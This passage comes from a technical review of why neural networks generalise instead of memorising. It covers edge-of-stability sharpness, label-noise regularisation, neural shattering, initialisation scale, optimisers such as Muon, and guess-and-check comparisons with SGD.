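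A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to learn the wrong function when the inputs are noisy. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped some of the input bits during training and tested whether transformers learned the function that had generated the labels. They measured complexity by sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to an input that alter the answer, averaged over all inputs. The transformers learned parities of a few bits but usually failed on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, even though their predictions on noisy inputs were close to the best possible. Noise makes neighbouring inputs harder to tell apart, so the best predictor for noisy data is usually less sensitive than the true function.

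To separate simplicity from accuracy, Peters and colleagues chose a true function and a much less sensitive alternative that were almost equally accurate on the noisy data. The transformers moved towards the alternative. When the researchers changed the loss to reward sensitivity, some transformers learned the true function instead, but only for a narrow range of reward strengths. LSTMs, an older type of network with a weaker preference for simple functions, overfitted the training data and so did not learn the true function.

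## The view that noise and large steps rule out memorising solutions

Some researchers think networks avoid memorising solutions because training takes large steps, usually on random batches of data, which make the steps noisy. They argue that a memorising solution needs finely tuned weights, so the loss rises steeply around it and training with large or noisy steps can't settle there. Norms, margins and the order of learning, by contrast, would matter even if gradient descent moved in infinitely small steps.

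### The steepest minimum that training can settle in

Close to a minimum w*, the loss as a function of one weight is roughly a constant plus ½c(w − w*)², where c is the curvature. The gradient is c(w − w*), so a step of size η gives

new distance from w* = (1 − ηc) × old distance.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηc lies between −1 and 1, so c must be below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give an example with a curvature of 20. A step size of 0.09 multiplies the distance by −0.8, so the weight overshoots the minimum each time but gets closer to it. A step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, and the overshoots grow without limit.

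With many weights, the loss near a minimum has a separate curvature in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the same rule applies to each. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, must therefore be below 2/η, which is 200 at a step size of 0.01. If every memorising solution is sharper than that and some structured solution is flatter, gradient descent with this step size can settle only at the structured one.

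### Training near the limit

Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness of networks during full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness rose until it reached 2 divided by the step size, then stayed at or just above that value. One network, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, began to oscillate along its steepest direction when the sharpness passed 200. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, then resumed an uneven decline. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately rose to the new limit of 300.

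Large steps thus change which solutions training reaches. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, its sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The pattern is less regular in two common cases. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls late in training, because the loss has little curvature once the network classifies the examples by a wide margin. With SGD, the sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower.

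A model with two weights shows why training near the limit need not diverge. Let the output be the product ab, the correct answer 1 and the loss ½(ab − 1)². The zero-loss solutions form the curve ab = 1, where the sharpness is a² + b². If e = ab − 1 is the current error, a step of gradient descent changes a to a − ηeb and b to b − ηea. Multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (a² − b²).

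Any moderate error, positive or negative, therefore brings a and b closer in size, which lowers the sharpness along the curve. If the sharpness is above 2/η, the error grows, a and b even out faster, and the sharpness falls until the oscillation dies down. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyses why training on another simple function ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

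Many researchers claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation, though Cohen and colleagues did not. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) cites experiments and theory in which flatter minima tend to do better on new data.

### Drift caused by label noise

Noise can produce a similar preference even when the steps are small. Suppose each step in the two-weight model uses the answer 1 + z, where z is fresh random noise. The error is then ab − 1 − z, which doesn't stay at zero even when ab = 1, so a and b keep getting closer in size. With η = 0.02 and z equal to +0.5 or −0.5 at random, a² − b² halves about every 7,000 steps. Halving the step size quadruples the number of steps this takes. Without the noise, training stops wherever it first reaches the curve.

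Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for squared loss and models with bounded derivatives. SGD with independent label noise is attracted to a zero-loss solution exactly when that solution is a local minimum, among the zero-loss solutions, of

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ |∇f(xᵢ; θ)|².

R measures how strongly the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. At a zero-loss solution, R is also proportional to the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions, so the drift moves the weights towards solutions where the loss is flatter on average.

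One of their examples recovers a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The model writes the matrix as UUᵀ, so R is proportional to the sum of squared weights in U, which equals the nuclear norm of UUᵀ. Training started from the identity matrix, far from the tiny weights that the low-rank results for matrix factorisation require. The model soon fitted the measurements with or without label noise. Its test error stayed large without the noise but fell to zero with it, though much more slowly than the training error did.

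In two-layer ReLU networks with a single input, the drift favours functions that switch as rarely as possible between curving upwards and downwards. For instance, if three neighbouring points lie on a line, the function should be straight between them. When Blanc and colleagues trained such networks on 12 points without label noise, the result varied considerably with the random initialisation.

Ordinary SGD doesn't alter the labels, so its noise disappears and the drift stops once the network fits every example exactly. Blanc and colleagues suggest that hard-to-fit data could have the same effect as label noise, because the errors stay large for a long time, but they leave this as an open problem.

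### Training without random batches

If noise from random batches were the main reason networks avoid memorising, full-batch training should generalise badly. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10. Without data augmentation, SGD reached 84.32% accuracy with standard settings and 90.07% with tuned ones, while training with no randomness reached 89.17%. On a fixed tenfold expansion of the dataset, SGD reached 95.20% and full-batch training reached 95.11%.

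The full-batch runs that matched SGD also used gradient clipping and an explicit regulariser, which may have replaced part of the effect of noise. Without them, longer full-batch training reached 88.44% on the expanded dataset. That is about seven points below SGD, but a network that had only memorised its training images would score around 10%. Batch noise can improve a solution, but these networks didn't need it to avoid memorising. These results don't rule out the argument from large steps, because the stability limit applies to full-batch training too.

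### The flattest version of a function

Another objection is that sharpness can change even when the function stays the same. In the two-weight model, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. ReLU networks can be rescaled in a similar way, since multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues used this rescaling in 2017 to show that a solution that generalises well can be made arbitrarily sharp.

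Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, point out that rescaling can make a function arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. The sharpness has a minimum where the layers are balanced, as at a = b in the two-weight model. Large steps can therefore still exclude a memorising function if even its flattest version is too sharp.

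### Networks with one input

For two-layer ReLU networks with a single input, squared loss and noisy labels, the flattest lookup table is very sharp. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied all stable solutions, meaning all settings of the weights where the sharpness is at most 2/η. If the inputs lie between −m and m, with m at least 1, and the training loss is L, every stable solution satisfies

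∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + m√(2L).

The function f is made of straight pieces, so the left side adds up the changes in slope at its kinks, each weighted by g(x). This weight is largest in the middle of the training inputs and falls towards zero at the ends. A kink in the middle adds more to the total because the unit that produces it is active on many examples. Changing that unit's weights changes the output on all of these examples, so the examples' contributions to the curvature add up. For an exact fit, the weighted total can be at most 9.5 when η = 0.1 and at most 99.5 when η = 0.01.

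Suppose the labels at n equally spaced inputs are pure noise of typical size σ. Neighbouring labels differ by about σ over a distance proportional to 1/n, so an exact fit has slopes of order σn. Most of the n points have a slope change of about that size, so the changes add up to order σn². Qiao and colleagues proved that the weighted total of these changes is at least of this order for every exact fit, however wide the network is. Gradient descent can therefore settle at an exact fit only if its step size is of order 1/n² or smaller, so ten times as much data requires steps a hundred times smaller.

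They also proved that stable solutions can't overfit away from the ends of the data range. With evenly distributed inputs, the gap between training and test error in the middle two thirds of the range shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. When the labels are noisy, large steps prevent memorisation here by keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They didn't prove that gradient descent reaches a stable solution with a low loss, although it did in their experiments.

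### Neural shattering

The protection weakens rapidly as the input dimension grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Each ReLU unit there has a flat boundary and is active on one side of it. For a boundary at distance t from the centre, the weight that corresponds to g is about (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9, this is 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten.

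A high-dimensional ball of inputs has most of its volume near the surface, and there are exponentially many directions in which a unit can cut off a small cap. Many units can therefore each isolate a few training examples, which Liang and colleagues call neural shattering. Because each of these units is active on hardly any examples, it can have very large weights without making the solution noticeably sharper.

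They proved that the worst-case gap between training and test error for stable solutions can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap in 50 dimensions takes about 47 million times as much data. For solutions that minimise the loss plus weight decay, the gap shrinks as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it.

Training does find shattered solutions. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 units on 512 examples of a ten-dimensional linear function, with label noise of variance 1. At a step size of 0.9, the sharpness stayed near the stability limit of 2.2, but most units were active on no more than about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error against the noise-free function was 1.105, so the network had essentially memorised the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055. The smaller step relaxes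 the stability limit, so the limit can't explain the lower error.

The arrangement of the inputs matters as well as their dimension. If all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a plane can separate any one of them from the rest. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, proved that a network with at most n units can then fit any labels between −D and D on n examples, with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 examples and D = 1, this memorising solution is stable at any step size up to about 1.99.

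Data with a simpler structure are harder to shatter. If the inputs lie on a few lines or planes, the error bound depends on the dimension of those lines or planes instead of the full space. Liang and colleagues used the same procedure to train networks on noisy labels in 50 dimensions, with inputs either on a sphere or on a union of 20 lines. The error against the noise-free function was 1.02 for the sphere, about the variance of the noise, and 0.07 for the lines. A network trained on 30,000 MNIST images also resisted fitting the noise for tens of thousands of steps, whereas one trained on Gaussian inputs fitted it quickly. Large steps may therefore help on natural images, but only because of the images' structure.

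### When the lookup table is flatter than the rule

A lookup table can be flatter than the structured solution. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, constructed both for inputs made of d numbers, each +1 or −1, where the correct answer is the product of the first two. The lookup table has one unit for each training example, while the structured network can use just four, one for each combination of the first two numbers. If both use the same scale for their weights, their curvatures have the same sum, so they are equally flat on average.

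The lookup table has a lower sharpness, meaning its largest curvature is smaller, than the structured network. With d = 20, 1,000 examples and a weight scale of 1, the curvatures of each network add up to 22. Each unit of the lookup table responds to a different example, so this total is spread equally over 1,000 directions and the sharpness is 0.022. In the structured network, about 250 examples share each unit and push its weights in similar directions, which gives a sharpness of about 1. A step size of 3 would therefore make the structured network unstable but not the lookup table, even though the structured network's squared weights add up to only 16, compared with 382,000 for the lookup table.

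Harwani found the same pattern in transformers trained on addition modulo 97 and 113. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers training towards flat regions by lowering the loss at an unfavourable point near the current weights. SAM without weight decay found the flattest solutions, but none of its 180 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on held-out pairs. With weight decay, 99% of 200 runs exceeded that level, with or without SAM, though their solutions were sharper. For one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113, the average sharpness was 0.055 with weight decay alone and 0.0007 with the weakest setting of SAM alone. Part of this difference may reflect the models' confidence, because cross-entropy loss flattens as the scores grow. Even so, flatness wasn't enough to make the models generalise. Adding SAM to weight decay did reduce the number of passes through the training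 data needed to generalise, by up to a factor of four.

Qiao and Wang proved that two-layer networks with one input and logistic loss can fit arbitrary labels at very flat solutions. They constructed a fit in which every score has size γ and the sharpness is at most a constant times (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), which tends to zero as γ grows and the network becomes more confident. Flatness therefore doesn't rule out memorising with logistic loss, although it does with squared loss and one input. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size didn't reach these solutions, especially when there were many examples, so how training reaches a solution may matter as well as whether it could stay there.

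The random-label experiments are also hard to reconcile with the view that noise and large steps always rule out memorising solutions. Networks memorised random labels when trained with the same step sizes and batch noise that had led to good solutions on true labels.

### Measured basins

Sharpness describes only the steepest direction. Other experiments estimate the volume of the whole basin, the region around a solution where the training loss stays low. They measure how far one can move from the solution in many random directions before the loss exceeds a threshold. In a network with p parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of the pth power of this distance. With 100,000 parameters, increasing the distance by 1% in every direction makes the volume about 10⁴³² times as large.

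In 2020, Huang and colleagues used this method to compare ordinary solutions with "poisoned" ones, memorising solutions produced by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reports that Huang's poisoned basins were much smaller, both for a two-dimensional spiral and for photographs of house numbers. Fan and colleagues found the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Extra examples equal to about 3% of the training set were enough to shrink the basin noticeably, except in some CIFAR-10 runs with little poisoning.

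These results fit both the view that training avoids sharp solutions and the volume hypothesis. But fitting more examples constrains the weights more, so a basin might shrink even if the extra labels were correct. Fan and colleagues tested this by training networks on larger, correctly labelled datasets and measuring their basins on only a small part of the data. Measured on the same 60 MNIST images, the solution trained on all 60,000 images had a much smaller basin than one trained on only those 60. Yet networks trained on the full dataset classified 97.7% of new images correctly, compared with 67.5% for those trained on 60.

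The solution that worked best on new inputs was therefore sharp compared with other solutions for the small dataset, and training on that dataset never reached it. Adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the basins more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, so most sharp solutions are probably bad and a few are very good. Among solutions trained on the same data, flatter ones still tended to do better, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) modestly improved test accuracy.

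The volume estimates are imperfect because the largest distance dominates the average and the method measures only the part of a basin that straight lines from the solution can reach. Rescaling the layers can also change the result, so Fan and colleagues matched the size of each random step to the size of the weights it altered. The differences in volume on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were large enough to outweigh these problems, but those for the spiral and for addition modulo 97 were closer to the variation between runs. In the addition task, the basin shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 passes through the training data, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply.

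## The view that networks memorise unless conditions prevent it

Researchers have offered volume, norm, order of learning and noise as general reasons why training avoids memorising. A fifth view is that there is no general reason. On this view, gradient-based training moves the weights to an exact fit that is easy to reach from where they started. Whether that fit follows the rule behind the data depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and any penalty on the weights. Standard training recipes would then generalise largely because people have adjusted them until they did.

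The evidence for this view comes from experiments that change one of these conditions while keeping the data and architecture fixed. The usual reply is that networks with standard random initialisation and common optimisers rarely end up memorising when the data follow a rule. This reply is much more convincing for some of the experiments than for others.

### Training on random labels first

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, gave image classifiers a bad start in three steps.

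1. They copied each training image several times, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave every copy a random label.
2. They trained a network on these copies with plain SGD, starting from ordinary random weights, until it fitted the random labels.
3. They switched to the original images with their true labels and trained the network again.

The first two steps don't use the true labels. Plain SGD here means SGD without data augmentation, an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared weights) or momentum (which adds a running average of past gradients to each step). The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was within 0.01 percentage points of 100% in every case.

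| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| L2 penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| augmentation and L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, the same network, data and loss led to two exact fits whose accuracy on new images differs by 29 percentage points. The worse fit still does better than the 10% expected from guessing, so it is not a pure lookup table. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with four architectures on four datasets. The drop in accuracy reached about 40 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and was smaller for DenseNet than for the other architectures.

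Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during training and divided each distance by the norm of the final weights. From a random start, ResNet18's weights moved 0.95 to fit the true labels and 0.87 to fit the random ones. Starting from the random-label solution, plain SGD moved them only 0.21 to fit the true labels, which suggests that it changed the memorising network just enough to get the training answers right. With all three additions, the distance was 12.4. A ratio that large is possible only if the starting weights had at least 11.4 times the norm of the final ones, so training must have shrunk the weights enough to erase most of what the network had stored.

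A linear model trained by least squares from zero still ends at the smallest-norm fit to the true labels if it first fits random labels on the same inputs. A neural network differs because fitting the random labels also changes its hidden units, and training on the true labels then starts from those changed units. The altered copies of the images may add to the effect, since they are new inputs.

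These results are hard to reconcile with the norm and noise views. On ResNet50, a deeper network, plain SGD reached solutions with larger norms from the bad start than from a random start. Small deliberate changes to the images also caused these networks to make mistakes more easily, which suggests narrow margins. Even with a step size of 0.1 for the first 150 passes through the data and batches of 128 images, ordinary batch noise was not enough to move the network to a better solution. The results are easier to reconcile with the volume hypothesis, because it concerns random weights and the bad start is not a random draw.

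Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had assumed. Their table complicates this conclusion, because momentum alone closed almost the whole gap without adding any penalty. At the usual setting of 0.9, momentum moves the weights about ten times as far under a steady gradient, so larger effective steps may partly explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues also note that unusual step sizes might let plain SGD recover from a bad start, and they used standard schedules to avoid this.

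The usual reply is correct about practice here, because nobody begins by fitting random labels and common recipes include at least one of the additions. But if plain SGD were strongly biased towards structured solutions from any starting point, it would have moved further than 0.21.

### How large weights keep a network near its start

A bad start can also be random. In a homogeneous network of order L, multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^L and its derivative with respect to each weight by α^(L−1). To change its outputs by the fixed amount that the labels require, the network can move its weights 1/α^(L−1) times as far. Relative to their new size, they move only 1/α^L times as far. In a two-layer network, making the weights 10 times as large therefore reduces their relative movement by a factor of about 100. (This assumes that the outputs start near zero, which researchers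 can arrange by pairing units that cancel each other.)

When the weights barely move, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights barely changes for each input. These gradients act as fixed features, and training only fits a linear model to them. This is the kernel regime, in which the neural tangent kernel stays constant. The network can't develop hidden units suited to the rule, so it generalises only if its random starting features already suit the data.

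Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly how the preferred norm changes with the initialisation scale in a simple case. Each weight of a linear model is a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and every u and v starts at α. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimises

Σ α² q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

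For small z, q is close to z²/4, so with large starting weights the model minimises the sum of squares. For large z, q grows roughly as |z| log|z|, so as α shrinks towards zero the model's solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the earlier equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, this moves the solution from near (1, 2) to near (0, 2.5).

| Starting value α | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
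|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |

The choice matters when the rule uses only a few of many inputs. With r relevant inputs out of d, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise, while the fit with the smallest sum of squares needs on the order of d. For r = 5 and d = 10,000, that is 46 examples against 10,000, ignoring constants. With a few hundred examples, both models would fit the training data perfectly, but the one with large starting weights would do badly on new inputs.

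Table completion gives an even clearer case of memorising. Woodworth and colleagues trained factorised models on 60 of the 100 entries of a 10×10 table of rank 1. The result depended on α²k, where α is the scale of the starting weights and k is the number of columns in each factor. When α²k was far below 1, training nearly minimised the nuclear norm, as the low-rank results would suggest. When it was far above 1, the model learned the known entries but left the missing ones at their random starting values. A factorised model with large starting weights is then a lookup table, like a model that trains each entry separately. At a given α, wider models are more likely to memorise, because the boundary α²k = 1 falls at α = 0.1 for k = 100 but at α = 0.01 for k = 10,000.

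### How badly large weights hurt neural networks

The damage in ordinary networks ranges from slight to total. Woodworth and colleagues trained a network with 5,000 hidden ReLU units on MNIST until it fitted every training digit. The test error was about 1.4% when they multiplied the standard starting weights by 2 or less, and about 2.4% when they multiplied them by 50 or more. Training only the output layer on top of random hidden units gave a similar error, 2.7%. A network that misclassifies 2.4% of new digits has not memorised in any useful sense, so even networks in the kernel regime can generalise when random features suit the data.

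In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) trained two-layer networks with sine units on three sets of photographs, without explicit regularisation. As they increased only the spread of the first layer's starting weights, training accuracy stayed perfect but test accuracy fell towards chance.

They explain this by how similar two inputs look to the hidden layer. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ, the expected overlap between the hidden responses to inputs x and x′ is at most

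h exp(−σ²|x − x′|²/2),

where h is the number of hidden units. When σ times the distance between the inputs is 1, the exponential is 0.61. When it is 5, the exponential is about 0.000004. Every image then produces a pattern of its own, even if it closely resembles another image of the same class, and a gradient step that corrects one example does almost nothing for any other. This is the opposite of the situation in which Chatterjee's shared gradients favour the rule.

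ReLU networks lost less accuracy in the same experiments. Multiplying a ReLU network's first layer by a constant multiplies all hidden responses by that constant and leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the examples don't become unrelated. Mehta and colleagues attribute the remaining drop to how the loss function responds to larger outputs. The near-total failure therefore happens only when both the unit and the scale are unusual.

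Standard initialisation only narrowly avoids this range. In experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, the usual He initialisation, which sets the spread of the weights according to the number of inputs to each unit, put networks just outside the kernel regime. They suggest that people who tuned initialisation for good results may have settled on the largest scale that still generalises, because smaller weights favour sparse or low-rank solutions but leave training stuck for longer near the saddle point at zero.

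### What makes training forget its start

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested how far this holds in a modern image classifier. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of its starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain SGD, a small step size of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale. Extending the training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged.

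This network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs to a standard size, so larger weights in its convolutional layers hardly change the function it computes at the start. They mainly slow its learning, because weights 25 times as large have gradients 25 times as small, so each step changes their direction 625 times less. If random weights give almost the same distribution of functions at every scale, the simplest form of the volume hypothesis can't explain a gap of 26 points. Das and colleagues likewise conclude that the starting network's bias towards simple functions matters less in practice than the regularisation that builds up during training.

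They estimate how quickly that happens by adding up a quantity at each training step, which differs for each source of regularisation. For the noise and finite steps of SGD, it is the squared step size divided by the batch size. With a step size of 0.001, the total was about 0.0007 after 300 passes and only 0.012 after 5,000, which would explain why longer training didn't help. For an L2 penalty of strength λ, the quantity is λ times the step size, and a total of T would by itself shrink the starting weights by a factor of e^(−T). With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the total was about 0.94, enough to shrink them to 39% of their original size, and a gap of 17.4 points remained. With λ = 0.005, the total was about 4.7, enough to shrink them below 1%, and the gap fell below one point. These formulas come from simple models, so they are only a guide to interpreting a network like this one.

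Adam reduced the gap to 4.3 points without weight decay, and Muon reduced it to 4.0. A standard SGD recipe with a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation removed the gap, with 94.2% accuracy at both extremes.

The usual reply therefore almost fully answers the evidence on initialisation scale, at least for image classifiers of this kind. But it relies on large steps, adaptive updates and penalties, which are the conditions that are necessary according to the fifth view. The slow runs of plain SGD are close to gradient flow, which many of the theorems assume.

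### An optimiser that learns separate answers

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a network with two optimisers, starting from small weights, where gradient descent should favour simple solutions. One optimiser reached a structured solution and the other a memorising one. The network has to translate four symbols into four fixed vectors. It has seven input sources, each with its own code for the symbols and its own first layer, and seven outputs, each with its own last layer. All signals pass through a shared 64×64 matrix in the middle, and there are no nonlinear units.

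The training data link each source to two outputs, so the network is trained on 14 of the 49 possible pairs. It can translate every source's code into one common code, which needs a shared map of rank 4. Alternatively, it can learn a separate route for each of the 14 pairs, which needs at most 14 × 4 = 56 of the 64 available dimensions. Both solutions have zero training loss, but only the common code gives correct answers on the other 35 pairs.

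SGD learned a shared matrix of approximately rank 4 and answered the unseen pairs correctly. Spectral GD, a simplified Muon that sets all the non-zero singular values of each gradient matrix to 1, also reached zero loss. But it learned a shared matrix with a much higher effective rank and failed on the unseen pairs.

The explanation starts from the fact that gradient descent learns routes one by one. A route used by many pairs receives a learning signal from all of them, so it grows faster than a route used by only one. When training starts from small weights, even moderately faster growth lets the shared route fit the data before the separate ones have developed. Spectral GD removes this difference in speed by making all the directions in a gradient matrix equally strong. Which routes develop first then depends on other factors, such as the random initial weights.

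The formulas for a two-layer linear network show how large the difference is. Suppose one direction in the data has strength 4 and another has strength 1, and the network's learned strength starts at 0.001 in both. Under gradient flow, the weaker direction has reached only 0.008 when the stronger one is half learned. Under Spectral GD with tiny steps and a start near zero, both grow as t² until they are fully learned, so the weaker direction is complete when the stronger one is a quarter learned.

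Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a small transformer with the full Muon optimiser. The task was to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed jumps. Training included jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used jumps of −2. The network trained with SGD handled the new jump nearly as well as a jump of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. Adding weight decay to Muon didn't help.

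This result is fragile. Adam and its variant AdamW also failed on the new jump, and even SGD failed when the researchers switched from squared loss to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or added the ordinary hidden layers that most transformers have. The experiment therefore gives little reason to single out Muon, but it somewhat supports the view that networks need special conditions to reach the structured solution.

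Learning all directions at the same speed can also be an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position revealed the digit, and then tested the networks on images without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it first learned the handwritten digit, which was the stronger feature. When the pixel was intense, SGD concentrated on it, while Muon learned both features together and did better on the digits alone. SGD's reliance on the pixel is the weakness that Shah and colleagues found in a preference for simple features, and switching to Muon reduced it.

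The usual reply is weaker against these results than against those from unusual starting weights, because Muon is now used in practice. Dragutinović and colleagues cite its use in training the language model DeepSeek-V4. However, the tests are harsh because they leave out whole combinations of inputs and outputs, whereas an ordinary test set contains new examples of the same kinds as the training data. In experiments by Sager and colleagues, Muon with weight decay did generalise to randomly held-out pairs in modular addition.

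### Learning rules that hold on to the training answers

Sager and colleagues trained their network for addition modulo 31 with many other learning rules, and it fitted the training pairs with all of them. With backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, the network generalised using eight optimisers besides Adam. With direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to each layer through fixed random weights, it only memorised, as it did with feedback alignment and sign-SGD.

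To find out why, the researchers built three update rules that mix the gradient with a random vector at right angles to it. The mixed update had a cosine of 0.4 with the gradient, so the random vector was its larger component. The network still generalised under the rule that drew a new vector at every step, and under the rule that kept one vector but faded it out as the loss fell. It memorised under the third rule, which kept one vector at full strength.

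They explain the difference by looking at directions in which small changes to the weights leave the scores on the training pairs unchanged. The gradient of the loss is zero along these directions, so a true gradient does not oppose weight decay as it shrinks the weights there. If a learning rule adds a constant push b along such a direction, a simplified calculation that leaves out Adam's rescaling shows that the weight settles at b/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. With λ = 0.001, a push of only 0.01 holds the weight at 10. A push that changes at random largely averages out, and one that fades with the loss eventually disappears.

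The measured norms fit this account. The table gives the norm of the weights along the free directions after 15,000 passes through the data, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rule | Norm along free directions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New random vector at every step | 5.3 | generalises |
| Backpropagation with Adam | 5.9 | generalises |
| Fixed vector that fades with the loss | 6.6 | generalises |
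| Backpropagation with equal signals to all units | 7.2 | generalises |
| Deep feedback control | 8.5 | generalises |
| Direct feedback alignment | 26.3 | memorises |
| Feedback alignment | 26.6 | memorises |
| Fixed vector at full strength | 51.8 | memorises |
| Sign-SGD | 134.7 | memorises |

Deep feedback control computes its learning signal by steering the network's output towards the correct answer while the network runs. The norm of all the weights also separates the runs that generalised (13.1 to 26.7) from those that memorised (35.6 to 150). After 300 passes, when every run had fitted the training pairs and none could answer a held-out pair, the norm along the free directions already separated the two groups, but the total norm did not.

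No single threshold works for all settings, though. After 300 passes, some backpropagation runs with very weak weight decay had a higher norm along the free directions than some of the memorising rules, but they later generalised. The outcome can also fall between memorising and generalising. Raising the cosine between the fixed-vector update and the gradient from 0.4 to 0.7 increased average accuracy on held-out pairs from 0% to 55%, and raising it to 0.95 increased accuracy to 98%.

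Few people train networks with feedback alignment or a fixed random push, so the usual reply accounts for most of these cases, but not for another result from the same experiments. Sager and colleagues also trained randomly initialised networks on data that followed an exact rule, using ordinary backpropagation with Adam, the most common optimiser. Without weight decay, none of five runs generalised within 15,000 passes, and accuracy on held-out pairs was zero. With a weight decay of only 0.0001, all five runs generalised and averaged 99.5% accuracy.

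Networks evidently need fewer conditions to generalise on photographs than on modular addition, since the image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues generalised without any explicit regularisation. One likely reason is that photographs of the same class share visual patterns that the network can use from the first step of training. For modular addition, the network has to build the circle of numbers itself, and it can fit all the training pairs without it.

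## Whether random guessing finds the same solutions as gradient descent

Guess and check draws random networks until one fits the data. If the volume hypothesis is right, guess and check should do as well on new inputs as gradient descent, but if the optimiser keeps networks from memorising, it should do clearly worse. The comparison is only possible on a small scale, because a function that answers at random fits n examples from two classes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Fitting 16 examples therefore takes about 65,000 draws, and fitting 32 takes about 4.3 billion. With ten classes, fitting 30 examples would take about 10³⁰ draws.

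In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem by using the infinite-width approximation for the random networks. They trained networks repeatedly with SGD and its variants and recorded how often training produced each function. They compared this frequency with the estimated probability that a random network that fits the same data computes the function. The two correlated closely, so they concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference for simple functions. But because they relied on the approximation, it remains unclear what happens in networks of ordinary width.

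### Guessing the weights of small image classifiers

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check on a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that correctly classified a training set of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. This network can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training set doesn't guarantee generalisation. The guessed networks nevertheless did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models.

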